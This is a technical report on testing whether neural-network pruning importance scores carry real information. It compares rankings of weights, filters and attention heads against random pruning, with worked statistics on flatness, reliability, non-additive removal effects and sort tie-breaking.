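# Testing whether importance scores tell components apart: flat rankings and random pruning

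## Importance scores, pruning curves and random pruning

Pruning removes parts of a neural network, which is a stack of layers that turns an input, such as an image or a text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, which training adjusts to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error. Researchers have pruned networks since the late 1980s, mostly to save memory and computation. In the updated version of their 2023 survey, *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, Cheng, Zhang and Shi count more than three thousand pruning papers between 2020 and 2024.

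Most of these methods give each part an importance score, which estimates how much the network depends on it, and remove the parts with the lowest scores. Scores can be ranked even when they hardly differ or differ only by chance, so the ranking may not mean anything. The usual way to check is to compare removing the lowest-scoring parts with removing parts at random.

A component is any part of a network that can be removed as a unit. The smallest is a single weight. A neuron is one weighted sum in a layer, together with the weights that feed it. In convolutional networks, the standard design for images, the counterpart is a filter, a small pattern of weights that slides across the image and produces a channel. Transformers, the design behind language models, have attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Some also have experts, parallel sub-networks of which only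 a few process any given word. Whole layers can also be removed, as can edges, the connections from one component's output to another's input. Removing single weights (unstructured pruning) leaves scattered zeros in the network, which ordinary hardware runs no faster. Removing filters, heads or layers (structured pruning) leaves a smaller, regular network but usually loses more accuracy for the same number of weights removed.

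A ranking of components has two different uses. In compression, an engineer uses it to get a smaller network that still works, and it hardly matters which components were removed. In interpretability, the study of how networks compute, the ranking is itself the finding, because it supports a claim that some behaviour is located in certain components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, attributes capabilities to attention heads by switching off subsets of heads and fitting a regression to the changes in performance. Claims about circuits (subsets of components and connections that supposedly carry out one task) have the same form. An uninformative ranking may do little harm in compression if the network recovers anyway, but in interpretability it leads to a false statement about the network.

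### Four families of score

The cheapest score is the weight norm, the overall size of a component's weights:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_j w_{ij}^2}$$

where $w_{ij}$ are the weights of component $i$. It needs no data. The assumption behind it is that small weights produce small outputs, which the rest of the network will hardly miss.

First-order Taylor scores use the gradient, the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to each weight. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by roughly $-w\,\partial L/\partial w$, the slope times the distance moved, so the score is

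$$s = \left| w \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|$$

and a component's score is the sum over its weights. One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, yields the gradients for all components at once. The weak point is that a slope at the current value has to predict a jump all the way to zero. There is a further catch in trained networks, where the gradient averaged over the data is close to zero and positive and negative terms cancel. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, therefore square the product on each small batch of data before averaging. Other versions add a second-order term, $\tfrac12 w^2 H$, where $H$ is the curvature of the loss. Before training the gradient is far from zero, and for that setting Gollini Navarrete, Cuadrado Ávila and colleagues (2025), in *What Scalable Second-Order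 Information Knows for Pruning at Initialization*, keep both terms.

Activation-based scores look at what a component puts out on real inputs. A typical one is the mean size of the output $a_i$ over $N$ inputs:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |a_i(x_n)|$$

Variants measure how often a component's output is zero, or how much it varies from input to input. Some scores are hybrids. For example, Wanda, a popular score for language models, multiplies the size of each weight by the norm of the input that reaches it.

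The most direct score is the measured ablation effect. Ablation means switching a component off and measuring the change:

$$\Delta_i = L(\text{network without } i) - L(\text{network})$$

This takes at least one run over the data per component, so the other families approximate $\Delta_i$ with less compute. Switching off a component can mean setting its output to zero, to its average, or to its value on some other input, and the choice matters a great deal. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that a replacement value deletes information and can also feed the later layers something misleading or unfamiliar. They propose replacing the output with the constant that does the least damage. On a task where GPT-2 small, an early language model, has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, the damage under this optimal ablation was 11% of the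 damage under zero ablation for the median component, and 33% of the damage under mean ablation. So on this task, most of the damage under zero ablation came from the zero disrupting later layers rather than from the lost information.

### Spread and rank agreement

Two statistics recur in everything that follows. The coefficient of variation measures spread, that is, how much the scores differ relative to their average:

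$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}{\text{mean of the scores}}$$

Scores are flat when their coefficient of variation (CV) is small. The CV makes sense only for positive scores, and it depends on the form of the score. Squaring every score leaves the ranking unchanged but roughly doubles a small CV, so CVs are comparable only between scores of the same form.

The CV of the scores determines what fraction of components a recent pruning rule removes. *Effective Model Pruning* (Wang, Guralnik and colleagues, 2025) converts the scores into shares $\omega_i$ that add up to one and keeps the top $1/\sum_i \omega_i^2$ components, rounded down. For $N$ components, this "effective number" equals $N/(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$. The rule keeps half of the components when the CV is 1 and 99% when it is 0.1, so it removes almost nothing when the scores are flat.

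Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. One replaces the values in each list by their ranks, takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each component, and computes (if there are no ties)

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

for $n$ components. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Unrelated orders give 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.58 for four components and 0.09 for 128. A correlation of 0.5 among a handful of components is thus no evidence of anything.

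The correlation between two rankings of the same components measures reliability if both come from the same score, computed on different data or with different random seeds. It measures validity if one ranking comes from the score and the other from the measured damage. The ranking by damage is itself somewhat uncertain, because different ablation methods can order the components noticeably differently. In Li and Janson's experiment, the reference was a tailored ablation that replaces each component's value with its value on the same sentence with other names. The rank correlation with that reference was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

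### From a ranking to a pruning curve

Pruning a network from a list of scores requires several more choices, including whether to compare scores within layers or across them. Layer-wise selection compares scores only within a layer and removes a preset share of each layer. Global selection pools all the scores and removes the lowest-scoring components, so the ranking determines how much of each layer remains. Global selection only works if scores from different layers are on a common scale, which is doubtful in large language models. Cheng and colleagues note that some features in these models are up to 20 times larger than others.

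The pruning schedule also affects the result. One-shot pruning scores the components once and removes all the unwanted ones together. Iterative pruning removes a few, scores the rest again, and repeats. Rescoring helps because components interact, so two neurons that do the same job may each look dispensable until the other is removed. When Molchanov and colleagues removed 10,000 neurons from ResNet-101, an image classifier, in a single step, the final error was 25.3%, against 24.6% with repeated scoring. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues, 2025) compared the schedules more broadly and found one-shot pruning better when little is removed and iterative pruning better when much is. If the goal is to judge a score rather than to get the best network, one-shot pruning has the advantage that its outcome depends on one ranking, whereas the outcome of iterative pruning depends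 on dozens, each computed on a network that earlier removals have altered.

Retraining is further training after pruning, which lets the remaining components compensate for the loss. It is standard practice in compression, but it often takes too much compute for models with billions of weights, and methods such as Wanda skip it. Retraining makes the ranking harder to judge, because the final accuracy reflects both the choice of components and the network's capacity to recover from a poor choice. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) argue in *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* that the final accuracy of image networks depends more on this recovery than on which components were removed. They recommend reporting the drop in accuracy before retraining separately from the accuracy after it, along with how fast the network recovers and how much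 data it needs.

A pruning curve plots performance against the share of components removed. Each point is one pruned network, and the curve starts at the intact one. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, reviewed 81 papers and found that most drew their curves from three points or fewer, often from one. They ask for at least five, for example at compression ratios of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which means removing from 50% to about 97% of the weights. They also ask for means and standard deviations over repeated runs, because results can vary with the random seed. In their own experiments, near the point where accuracy collapses, the same gradient-based method at the same compression ratio gave 88% accuracy with one seed and 61% with another. The choice of horizontal axis can also change which method looks better. On ResNet-18, a smaller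 image classifier, global selection beat layer-wise selection at equal size but lost to it at equal theoretical speed.

### Random pruning as the null hypothesis

Random pruning removes components chosen at random. Blalock and colleagues include it among their baselines but describe it as a straw man, useful mostly for debugging. It deserves a more serious role in a test of rankings, where it can represent the null hypothesis that the order of the components carries no information about which ones can be removed with little harm to the network's performance. To test this, one prunes many random sets of the same size in the same way (with the same retraining, if any) and checks whether the ranking's result lies outside the range of the random results. A single random set is not enough because results vary between draws.

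Plain random pruning can still be too weak a baseline. A global ranking that removes most of its components from one oversized layer may beat it simply by sparing the narrow layers, even if the choice within each layer is arbitrary. A matched random control removes the same number of components from each layer as the ranking does, so the comparison tests only which components are chosen within each layer.

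Blalock and colleagues conclude from the literature that many methods beat random pruning when a large share of the network is removed, but not reliably when the share is small. Cheng and colleagues report a case in which two of three importance scores did worse than random pruning even at a large share. They removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, and did some retraining. Average accuracy on four sets of questions was then 54.3% for random pruning, 50.4% for a weight norm, 50.6% for Wanda and 57.5% for LLM-Pruner, which uses a Taylor score. The weight norm's deficit comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which it scored 41%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Averaged over the other three sets, it leads random pruning by 53.6% to 52.1%, while Wanda still trails at 50.5%. The table does not show the spread over random draws,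 so it is unclear whether gaps of a point or two are meaningful.

Interpretability studies often use a control other than random pruning. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares removing the top-ranked heads with removing heads whose scores are near zero, and finds a much larger drop for the top-ranked ones. This is good evidence that the two ends of the ranking differ, but it is a weaker test than a comparison with random heads, because the near-zero heads are the ones expected, from their scores, to be harmless to remove.

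### Three ways for a ranking to fail

A ranking may do no better than chance for any of three reasons, each with a different remedy. The table gives an invented example of each reason, using four components, A to D. "True damage" is the rise in loss from removing only that component.

| | True damage (A, B, C, D) | Score | Score measured again | CV of the score | Reliability (ρ) | Validity (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
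| Flatness | 1.00, 1.01, 0.99, 1.02 | 1.00, 1.01, 0.99, 1.02 | 1.00, 1.01, 0.99, 1.02 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Low reliability | 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7, 1.3 | 29%, then 22% | 0 | −0.2, then 0.4 |
| Low validity | 0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 2.0 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 45% | 1 | 0 |

When importance is nearly flat, even a perfect score barely improves on random pruning, because the components differ so little. Removing C, the least important component, has an effect of 0.99, while removing a random component has an average effect of 1.005. Both correlations equal 1, so the ranking would look excellent to anyone who checked only rank agreement. In practice, a score would rarely recover the order this exactly, because a measurement error of 0.02 would be enough to scramble it.

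A large coefficient of variation (CV) doesn't show that a ranking is reliable, because noise also spreads scores out. In the low-reliability example, the true damages differ with a CV of 16%, and noise makes the scores differ even more. The first measurement ranks B last, the second ranks C last, and the two orders are unrelated. More data per measurement would help. Computing the scores twice shows whether the ranking is repeatable. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) does this for 128 attention heads in a model that handles images and text, scoring each head by how much of its attention falls on the relevant part of the image. Rankings from two separate data sets correlated at 0.80 and shared six of their top eight heads. Switching off the top four heads cut average accuracy from 74.1% to 60.3%, while switching off four random heads cut it only to 73.5%.

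In the low-validity example, the score could be a weight norm. A weight norm involves no data, so it comes out the same every time, and it varies widely across components, but it measures something other than damage. C has the lowest score, yet removing it causes damage of 1.2, which is more than the average of 1.0 for a random pick and six times the damage from removing A. Collecting more data would not help, so one needs a different score.

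Molchanov and colleagues removed neurons from LeNet3, a small image network, without retraining it, and averaged the results over 50 seeds. Ranking neurons by weight norm did as badly as removing them at random, while Taylor scores came close to the ranking obtained by measuring the damage directly. Activation-based scores have a similar problem. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for language-specific neurons in 17 language models and found that the answer depended on which score was used, because a neuron can fire strongly for a language without affecting the loss much.

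A high validity figure can also mislead, because it can come from differences between layers alone. For the image network VGG11-BN, Molchanov and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between measured damage and an older Taylor score when they pool the filters of all layers, but the average correlation within single layers is 0.58. Most of that score's success came from distinguishing layers, and only a matched random control would show how much the choice of filters within a layer adds.

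## Why a smooth pruning curve does not show that the ranking is informative

Removing components lowers accuracy whatever the order, so a pruning curve falls even under a random ranking. A simple model can separate the part of the curve that depends on the ranking from the part that doesn't. The model applies a standard formula from plant and animal breeding to pruning. This application is original, and the numbers are invented for illustration.

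### The expected loss

Suppose a network has $n$ components, and removing component $i$ on its own lowers accuracy by $c_i$ points. This removal cost is the ablation effect, measured in accuracy instead of loss. The model assumes that removal costs add up, so removing a set of components costs the sum of their individual costs. It also assumes that costs and scores are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and the two are linearly related. The costs have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and their correlation with the scores is $r$, which plays the part of validity. (This is the ordinary linear correlation, but for normal variables it is close to Spearman's.)

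Random pruning of a share $p$ removes $np$ components at an average cost of $m$ each, so its expected loss is $npm$.

A ranking does better if low scores go with low costs. A component whose score lies $x$ standard deviations above the average score has an expected cost of

$$m + r\,s\,x$$

The relation is a straight line because the variables are assumed to be jointly normal. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa, 2022) traces this assumption back to the origins of the breeding formula.

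The remaining step is to find the average $x$ of the removed components. The lowest share $p$ of a normal distribution lies below the quantile $z$ and has an average of $-\varphi(z)/p$, where $\varphi(z) = e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$. For $p = 0.25$, $z$ is −0.67 and $\varphi(z)$ is 0.318, so the removed components score 1.27 standard deviations below the average. Each one costs $m - r s\,\varphi(z)/p$ in expectation, and multiplying by $np$ gives the total:

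$$L(p) = n p m - n\,s\,r\,\varphi(z)$$

The first term is the loss from random pruning, and the second is the entire gain from using the ranking. When $r$ is zero, the gain is also zero. *FAIR-Pruner* (2025) describes the same limiting case, in which the ranking is a random permutation relative to the true one, so the removed set is a random subset.

The formula assumes that $n$ is large. For a finite sample, *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates an exact result by David and Galambos, in which the expected value of the $k$-th lowest score replaces $x$. The difference is negligible for a hundred or more components.

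### The same formula in breeding

A breeder keeps the animals with the best measured trait and hopes that their offspring inherit the advantage. The measured trait is the inherited value plus noise from the environment, just as an importance score may be the true removal cost plus measurement error. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa (2020), in *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection response*, give the expected improvement as

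$$R = k\,\sigma_H\,\rho_{HI}, \qquad k = \frac{\varphi(z)}{p}$$

Here $\sigma_H$ is the standard deviation of the true merit, and $\rho_{HI}$ is the correlation between the true merit and the index used for selection. If we replace $\sigma_H$ with $s$ and $\rho_{HI}$ with $r$, then $R$ is the saving per removed component.

Breeders distinguish this response from the selection differential, which is calculated from the measured trait. *Some Nondegenerate Limit Laws for the Selection Differential* (Nagaraja, 1982) defines the differential as the average of the top $k$ of $n$ values minus the population mean, in standard deviations. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* gives the breeder's equation, in which the response equals the selection differential times the heritability, the genetic share of the trait's variance. In pruning, the differential is how far the removed components'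 average score lies below the overall average, and the response is the same difference in true importance. If the score is the true importance plus independent noise, the heritability is $r^2$, which is also the score's reliability, the correlation between two measurements of it.

### An example with 144 heads

Take 144 attention heads, the number in GPT-2 small, with an average removal cost of 0.10 accuracy points. Removing a quarter of them at random costs 36 × 0.10 = 3.60 points on average. Let each score be the true cost plus noise with a standard deviation $e$ of 0.05 points. Then

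$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

*Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) uses the same expression for the correlation between a true value and its noisy estimate.

In the flat case the true costs have a standard deviation $s$ of 0.01 points, so $r$ is 0.20. The gain is 144 × 0.01 × 0.196 × 0.318 = 0.09 points, and pruning by score costs 3.51 points instead of 3.60. In the uneven case $s$ is 0.08, $r$ is 0.85 and the gain is 3.10 points, which leaves a loss of 0.50. The rest of the curve follows from the same formula:

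| Share removed | Loss, random (points) | Loss by score, flat case | Loss by score, uneven case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.44 | 1.39 | −0.27 |
| 25% | 3.60 | 3.51 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 7.20 | 7.09 | 3.30 |
| 75% | 10.80 | 10.71 | 7.70 |
| 90% | 12.96 | 12.91 | 11.25 |

All three columns would plot as smooth curves. The flat ranking's curve is nearly the same as the straight line of random pruning, and without the random column, readers couldn't tell that the ranking had contributed almost nothing. The negative entry arises because, under a normal distribution with these values, removing about 15 of the 144 heads improves accuracy.

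Pruning heads in a single random order also gives a smooth curve. The loss at any point is the sum of many small losses, whose deviations from the average largely cancel. In the flat case, with a quarter of the heads removed, the loss under a random order is typically within about 0.05 points of 3.60. Even removing the highest-scored heads first produces a reasonable-looking curve, with a loss of 3.69 points.

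A single set of scores does not reveal this problem. In the flat case, the components' true importances have a CV of 10%, but noise raises the CV of the scores to 51%, so a histogram of the scores would look fairly uneven. The 36 lowest scores add up to 1.27 points, so someone who trusted them would expect to lose that much by pruning those components, but would actually lose 3.51. Measuring the scores a second time would expose the problem, because the two measurements would correlate at only 0.04 in the flat case, compared with 0.72 in the uneven one.

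Detecting either gain requires a large enough test set. An accuracy $A$ on $N$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{A(1-A)/N}$. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates this as 4 points for 164 questions at 50% accuracy. For 1,000 questions at 80% accuracy, the standard error is 1.26 points. The gain in the flat case is one fourteenth of that, or less than one question in a thousand. The gain in the uneven case is about 2.5 times the standard error. But if each network answers a separate set of questions, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 1.8 points, so even this gain isn't decisive.

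Comparing the networks question by question on the same test set is more sensitive. If exactly one of the two is right on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is 1.0 point, so a gain of 3.10 points is about three standard errors. It would take roughly half a million questions for the flat gain to reach two standard errors. Published error bars may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%.

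### Two effects of flatness

How far does a ranking stand out from random pruning if measurement on the test set is perfect? Call one random choice of components a random mask. The loss under random masks of $np$ components varies with a standard deviation of about $s\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. Dividing the gain by this number gives

$$\frac{n\,s\,r\,\varphi(z)}{s\sqrt{np(1-p)}} = \frac{r\sqrt{n}\,\varphi(z)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

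A smaller spread $s$ shrinks the gain and the differences between random masks in the same proportion, so $s$ cancels when the gain is measured in standard deviations. In the example, the gain is 1.7 standard deviations in the flat case and 7.5 in the uneven case, and the whole difference comes from $r$.

If the score had no noise ($r = 1$), the ranking in the flat case would beat the average random mask by 8.8 standard deviations, which no random mask would plausibly match, but the gain would be only 0.46 points. So a ranking can be correct and highly statistically significant while making hardly any difference to the pruned network.

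Flatness therefore does harm in two ways. It makes the gain too small to matter, or to detect on a realistic test set, and if the noise stays fixed it also lowers $r$, because the same error scrambles costs that lie closer together. Writing out $r$ shows both effects at once:

$$\text{gain} = n\,\varphi(z)\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

From the uneven to the flat case, the spread falls by a factor of 8 and $r$ by a factor of 4.3, so the gain falls by a factor of about 35. Once the spread is well below the noise, halving the spread cuts the gain to a quarter. More data for scoring would raise $r$ but would not increase the spread in the true effects of removing the components.

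The assumed noise of 0.05 points is optimistic if the score is a measured drop in accuracy. If removing one head changes whether the answer is right on 1% of questions, the measured drop has a standard error of 0.32 points on 1,000 questions, and reducing that to 0.05 takes 40,000 questions. With noise of 0.32, $r$ is only 0.25 even in the uneven case, and the gain is 0.9 points. This is a good reason to score components by the change in loss, which also reflects changes in the model's confidence that are too small to change the answer.

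The expected curve depends on the score only through $r$, so two scores that are equally noisy but otherwise unrelated would give the same curve while removing largely different components. *Selection Plateau and a Sparsity-Dependent Hierarchy of Pruning Features* (2026) reports that many mathematically different scores reach nearly identical accuracy when they remove the same share of weights. In some of these cases, including the cluster in that paper's own experiment, the scores put the weights in equivalent orders. They therefore remove the same weights and give the same accuracy, whether or not the ranking is informative.

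The losses from removing individual heads are often skewed rather than normally distributed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) summarises ablation studies as finding a few critical heads and many dispensable ones. Suppose removing each of nine heads loses 1.30 points and removing each of the other 135 loses 0.02, which keeps the average across all 144 at 0.10. If a score ranks those nine highest and orders the rest at random, pruning a quarter of the heads by that score loses 0.72 points, against an average of 3.60 for random pruning. The score easily beats random pruning even though its order for the other 135 heads is meaningless. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) reports that randomness in the computation has a negligible effect on the scores of highly important units but can substantially affect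 those of less important units. Beating random pruning is therefore evidence that a score keeps the critical components, but not that it orders the others correctly.

### Where removal costs do not add up

The weakest assumption in the model is additivity. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured a large departure from it in GPT-2 small, on the same two-name task that Li and Janson used. The intact network favours the right name by a margin of 2.57. Three heads supply most of that margin directly, but removing all three lowers it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads and some others shift their output to compensate. Removing only the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their individual effects, which is 0.67.

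Random sets of eleven heads were roughly additive in the same experiment. So the first term of the formula may be fairly accurate even where the second is badly wrong, because a ranking can select components that substitute for one another.

In another invented example, 20 of the 144 heads form ten pairs. Removing one head of a pair has no effect, but removing both lowers performance by 1 point. Removing any of the other 124 heads lowers it by 0.10 points. Measured one at a time, the paired heads all score zero, so pruning the 36 lowest-scored heads removes all 20 of them plus 16 others, for a total loss of 11.6 points. A random mask of the same size removes both heads of a given pair only about 6% of the time and loses 3.7 points on average. The ranking does about three times as much damage as random pruning, even though each score correctly measures the effect of removing that head alone.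 Rescoring after each removal would reduce the loss to 2.6 points.

A better scoring formula may not help without rescoring. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component. When it does, no score built from those quantities can separate the two. Their method scores each head by how much its ablation effect grows after the three main heads are removed. It ranks a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact network.

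It is less clear that backups are really dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation comes from parts that were already pushing against the main signal in the intact network. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of a signal that carries a true-or-false judgement, from its normal value (+1) through absent (0) to inverted (−1), in four language models. The contribution of a later part $r$ to the right answer followed a straight line:

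$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of 81 such parts, 52 had a reliably negative slope $\gamma_r$ (here $r$ labels the part, not the correlation above), meaning they contribute more as the main signal weakens. Another 16 had a reliably positive slope and contribute less. On this account, no part switches on after an ablation, but the consequence for scoring is much the same. Ablating the main component also reduces the opposition to it, so the measured effect can understate its importance, and the effect of removing one part depends on whether the other is still there.

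Additivity can also fail in the opposite direction. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares removing the five heads that attend most strongly in the pattern needed to continue repeated text, removing the rest of a wider group that includes them, and removing the whole group. In four models, the first two effects sum to well over the third. This would be expected if the heads work in sequence, because removing some of them makes the others useless, and removing those too then has little further effect. Interactions between components also occur outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) finds compensation in an image model that depends on what the removed block computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

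A ranking computed on the intact network becomes less accurate as pruning proceeds. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) recomputed importance in pruned language models and compared the new order of the surviving structures in each layer with their original order. The rank correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 after removing 10% and 0.69 to 0.77 after removing 50%. Structures in the middle of the ranking moved the most. A one-shot pruning curve therefore tests the ranking most fairly when few components have been removed, but the expected gain from using the ranking is also small there.

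### Exact ties

Flat scores are sometimes exactly equal, and the pruning order then depends on how the software breaks ties. Ties are common when a score can take only a few values. On 1,000 questions, for example, accuracy moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so 144 heads with similar effects on accuracy share at most a couple of dozen values. Similarly, an activation-based score is exactly zero for every neuron that never fires on the chosen data.

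Programs usually list components layer by layer. A stable sort keeps tied items in their original order, so it puts tied components from early layers ahead of those from later layers. Suppose 60 heads in a 12-layer model tie for the lowest score, five in each layer, and the program prunes 36 heads. The first seven layers lose all five of their tied heads, the eighth loses one, and the last four lose none. A chart of removals by layer would suggest that early layers matter least, even though the tied heads all have the same score. If the program instead sorts from highest to lowest and removes heads from the end of the list, the same ties make the late layers look least important. An unstable sort doesn't fix this, because its order among ties is arbitrary but may well be the same on every run.

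Shuffling within ties fixes this. One assigns each component a random number, sorts by score and then by that number, prunes, and repeats with many seeds. In the example, each layer would lose three heads on average, and the apparent pattern would disappear. Only ties that straddle the cut-off affect which components are pruned, so their number is worth reporting.

Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, followed this procedure for ranked documents instead of network components. One of their scoring systems returned exactly zero for 97% of the claim-document pairs in one test. They broke ties by document identifier by default, then reshuffled the tied documents with 100 seeds fixed in advance and reported the mean and range of the results. The share of relevant documents in the top five was 96.0% under the default order and ranged from 95.7%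 to 97.0% across the shuffles, so the order of tied documents mattered little. Tie order could matter much more in pruning, because breaking ties by index can concentrate the removals in a few layers.

Shuffling does not change the order of near-ties. Sorting still separates two scores that differ only in the sixth decimal place, but their order may be as arbitrary as that of exact ties. Detecting this requires measuring the scores again on other data or with another seed.

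## Filter norms in image networks: scores that barely differ

Near-ties are common among the filter norms of convolutional networks. Norms don't depend on data, so repeating the measurement can't reveal near-ties, and one has to check the size of the differences. *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gave two conditions for pruning by smallest norm. The norms in a layer must vary enough for a threshold to separate the filters, and the smallest must be close to zero, so that the removed filters contribute almost nothing. Only the first condition concerns the ranking. If a layer's norms ran from 5 to 50, their order might well be informative even though no filter could be removed with little effect.

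Both conditions failed in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Most norms there were between 0.8 and 1.0, and the smallest was about 0.8. In the last layer of ResNet-110, trained on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small images in ten classes), the norms spanned about 0.3 and only one filter was near zero. The norms in that network's first layer spanned 1.7, with a large group around $10^{-6}$. He and colleagues count this group as another case of norms that are too close together, but here the closeness seems harmless, since filters that small can probably all be removed, in any order.

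Their alternative removes the filters closest to the layer's geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the filters. The reasoning is that the remaining filters can stand in for them. When 30% of the filters were removed during training, ResNet-18 reached 67.8% accuracy on ImageNet with this method and 67.1% with pruning by norm. On the deeper ResNet-34, both methods reached 71.8%. Neither comparison includes random pruning, so it is unclear how much either ranking contributed. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that accuracy fell by similar amounts across the methods He and colleagues compared.

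### A measure of flatness

Huang, Shao and colleagues (2020) applied the condition on variation in a systematic study of pruning scores, *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*. They illustrate the problem with two imaginary layers of four filters each. In the first, the norms are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.01, a coefficient of variation (CV) of 67%, and the last filter is the obvious one to remove. In the second, the norms are 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92, a CV of 0.8%, and there is little reason to pick the 0.91 filter even though its norm is the smallest.

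Huang and colleagues don't use the CV. They point out that variance alone is not enough, because the same variance matters less when the norms themselves are large, and they divide it by the mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}_r = \frac{\text{variance of the scores}}{\text{mean of the scores}}$$

When this "relative variance" is close to zero, they say that the score has an applicability problem in that layer.

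They computed the relative variance of eight scores in each layer of VGG16, a plain stack of convolutional layers. It was close to zero for two Taylor scores and for two scores taken from batch normalisation, a step that standardises each channel's output and then rescales and shifts it by learned factors. These four scores were flattest from the sixth layer onwards. The ℓ2 norm of the weights was also flat in most layers. The two activation-based scores and the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute weights, had large relative variances.

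### Why norms concentrate

Suppose that a filter's $d$ weights are independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the same for every filter in the layer. This is roughly what Huang and colleagues assume about trained networks. Each squared weight then has mean $\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma^2$. The sum of $d$ of them has mean $d\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}\,\sigma^2$, which gives a CV of $\sqrt{2/d}$. The norm is the square root of that sum, and taking a square root halves a small CV:

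$$\mathrm{CV}(\ell_2) \approx \tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

A 3×3 filter that reads 512 channels has $d = 4{,}608$ weights, so the CV is 1/96, or about 1%. If the average norm is 0.9, nearly all of 512 such filters would have norms between 0.87 and 0.93. Even if the damage from removing a filter were exactly proportional to its norm, pruning the quarter with the lowest norms would cause only 1.3% less damage than pruning a random quarter.

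Trained filters are less certain to fit the assumption. *Generalization Bounds for Magnitude-Based Pruning via Sparse Matrix Sketching* (2023) calls the distribution of trained weights an open question in general, but assumes a Gaussian. *Layer Collapse Can be Induced by Unstructured Pruning* (2024) plots the weights of three image models and two language models layer by layer and finds bell curves. But a bell-shaped histogram for a whole layer is weak evidence about the norms, which depend on whether all the filters share the same $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ varied by 5% from filter to filter, the histogram would look almost the same, while the CV of the norms would rise from 1% to about 5%.

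Huang and colleagues test whether the filters in a layer have equal variances, and between 94% and 100% of the layers pass, depending on the network. However, they use an absolute threshold, under which a layer passes if the variance of its filters' variances is at most 0.0001. In a layer of 512 filters with 4,608 weights each and a typical norm of 0.9, that quantity could not exceed 0.00002 even if a single filter held all the weight, so layers like this pass however unequal their filters are.

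Measurements by He and colleagues suggest that filters do differ in scale. If about 95% of the norms in ResNet-18's last layer lie between 0.8 and 1.0, their CV is 5% or 6%, roughly five times the value under the Gaussian assumption, so most of the spread must come from real differences between filters. The spread is still small, however. If damage is again assumed to be proportional to the norm, pruning the lowest quarter would do only about 7% less damage than pruning a random quarter.

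### Whether the ℓ1 norm escapes

Under the Gaussian assumption, the relative variance is $\sigma/(2\sqrt{d})$ for the ℓ2 norm and about $0.46\,\sigma$ for the ℓ1 norm. Only the ℓ2 value shrinks as filters get larger, so Huang and colleagues conclude that the ℓ1 norm is much less likely to give filters nearly equal scores.

The following check of that conclusion is original to this report. If we multiply every weight in a layer by 10, all the norms grow tenfold and the ranking stays the same. But the variance of the norms grows a hundredfold and their mean tenfold, so the relative variance becomes ten times larger. With batch normalisation after the layer, this rescaling would not change the network's output either. Relative variance therefore can't show whether a ranking is informative, because it depends on the scale of the weights.

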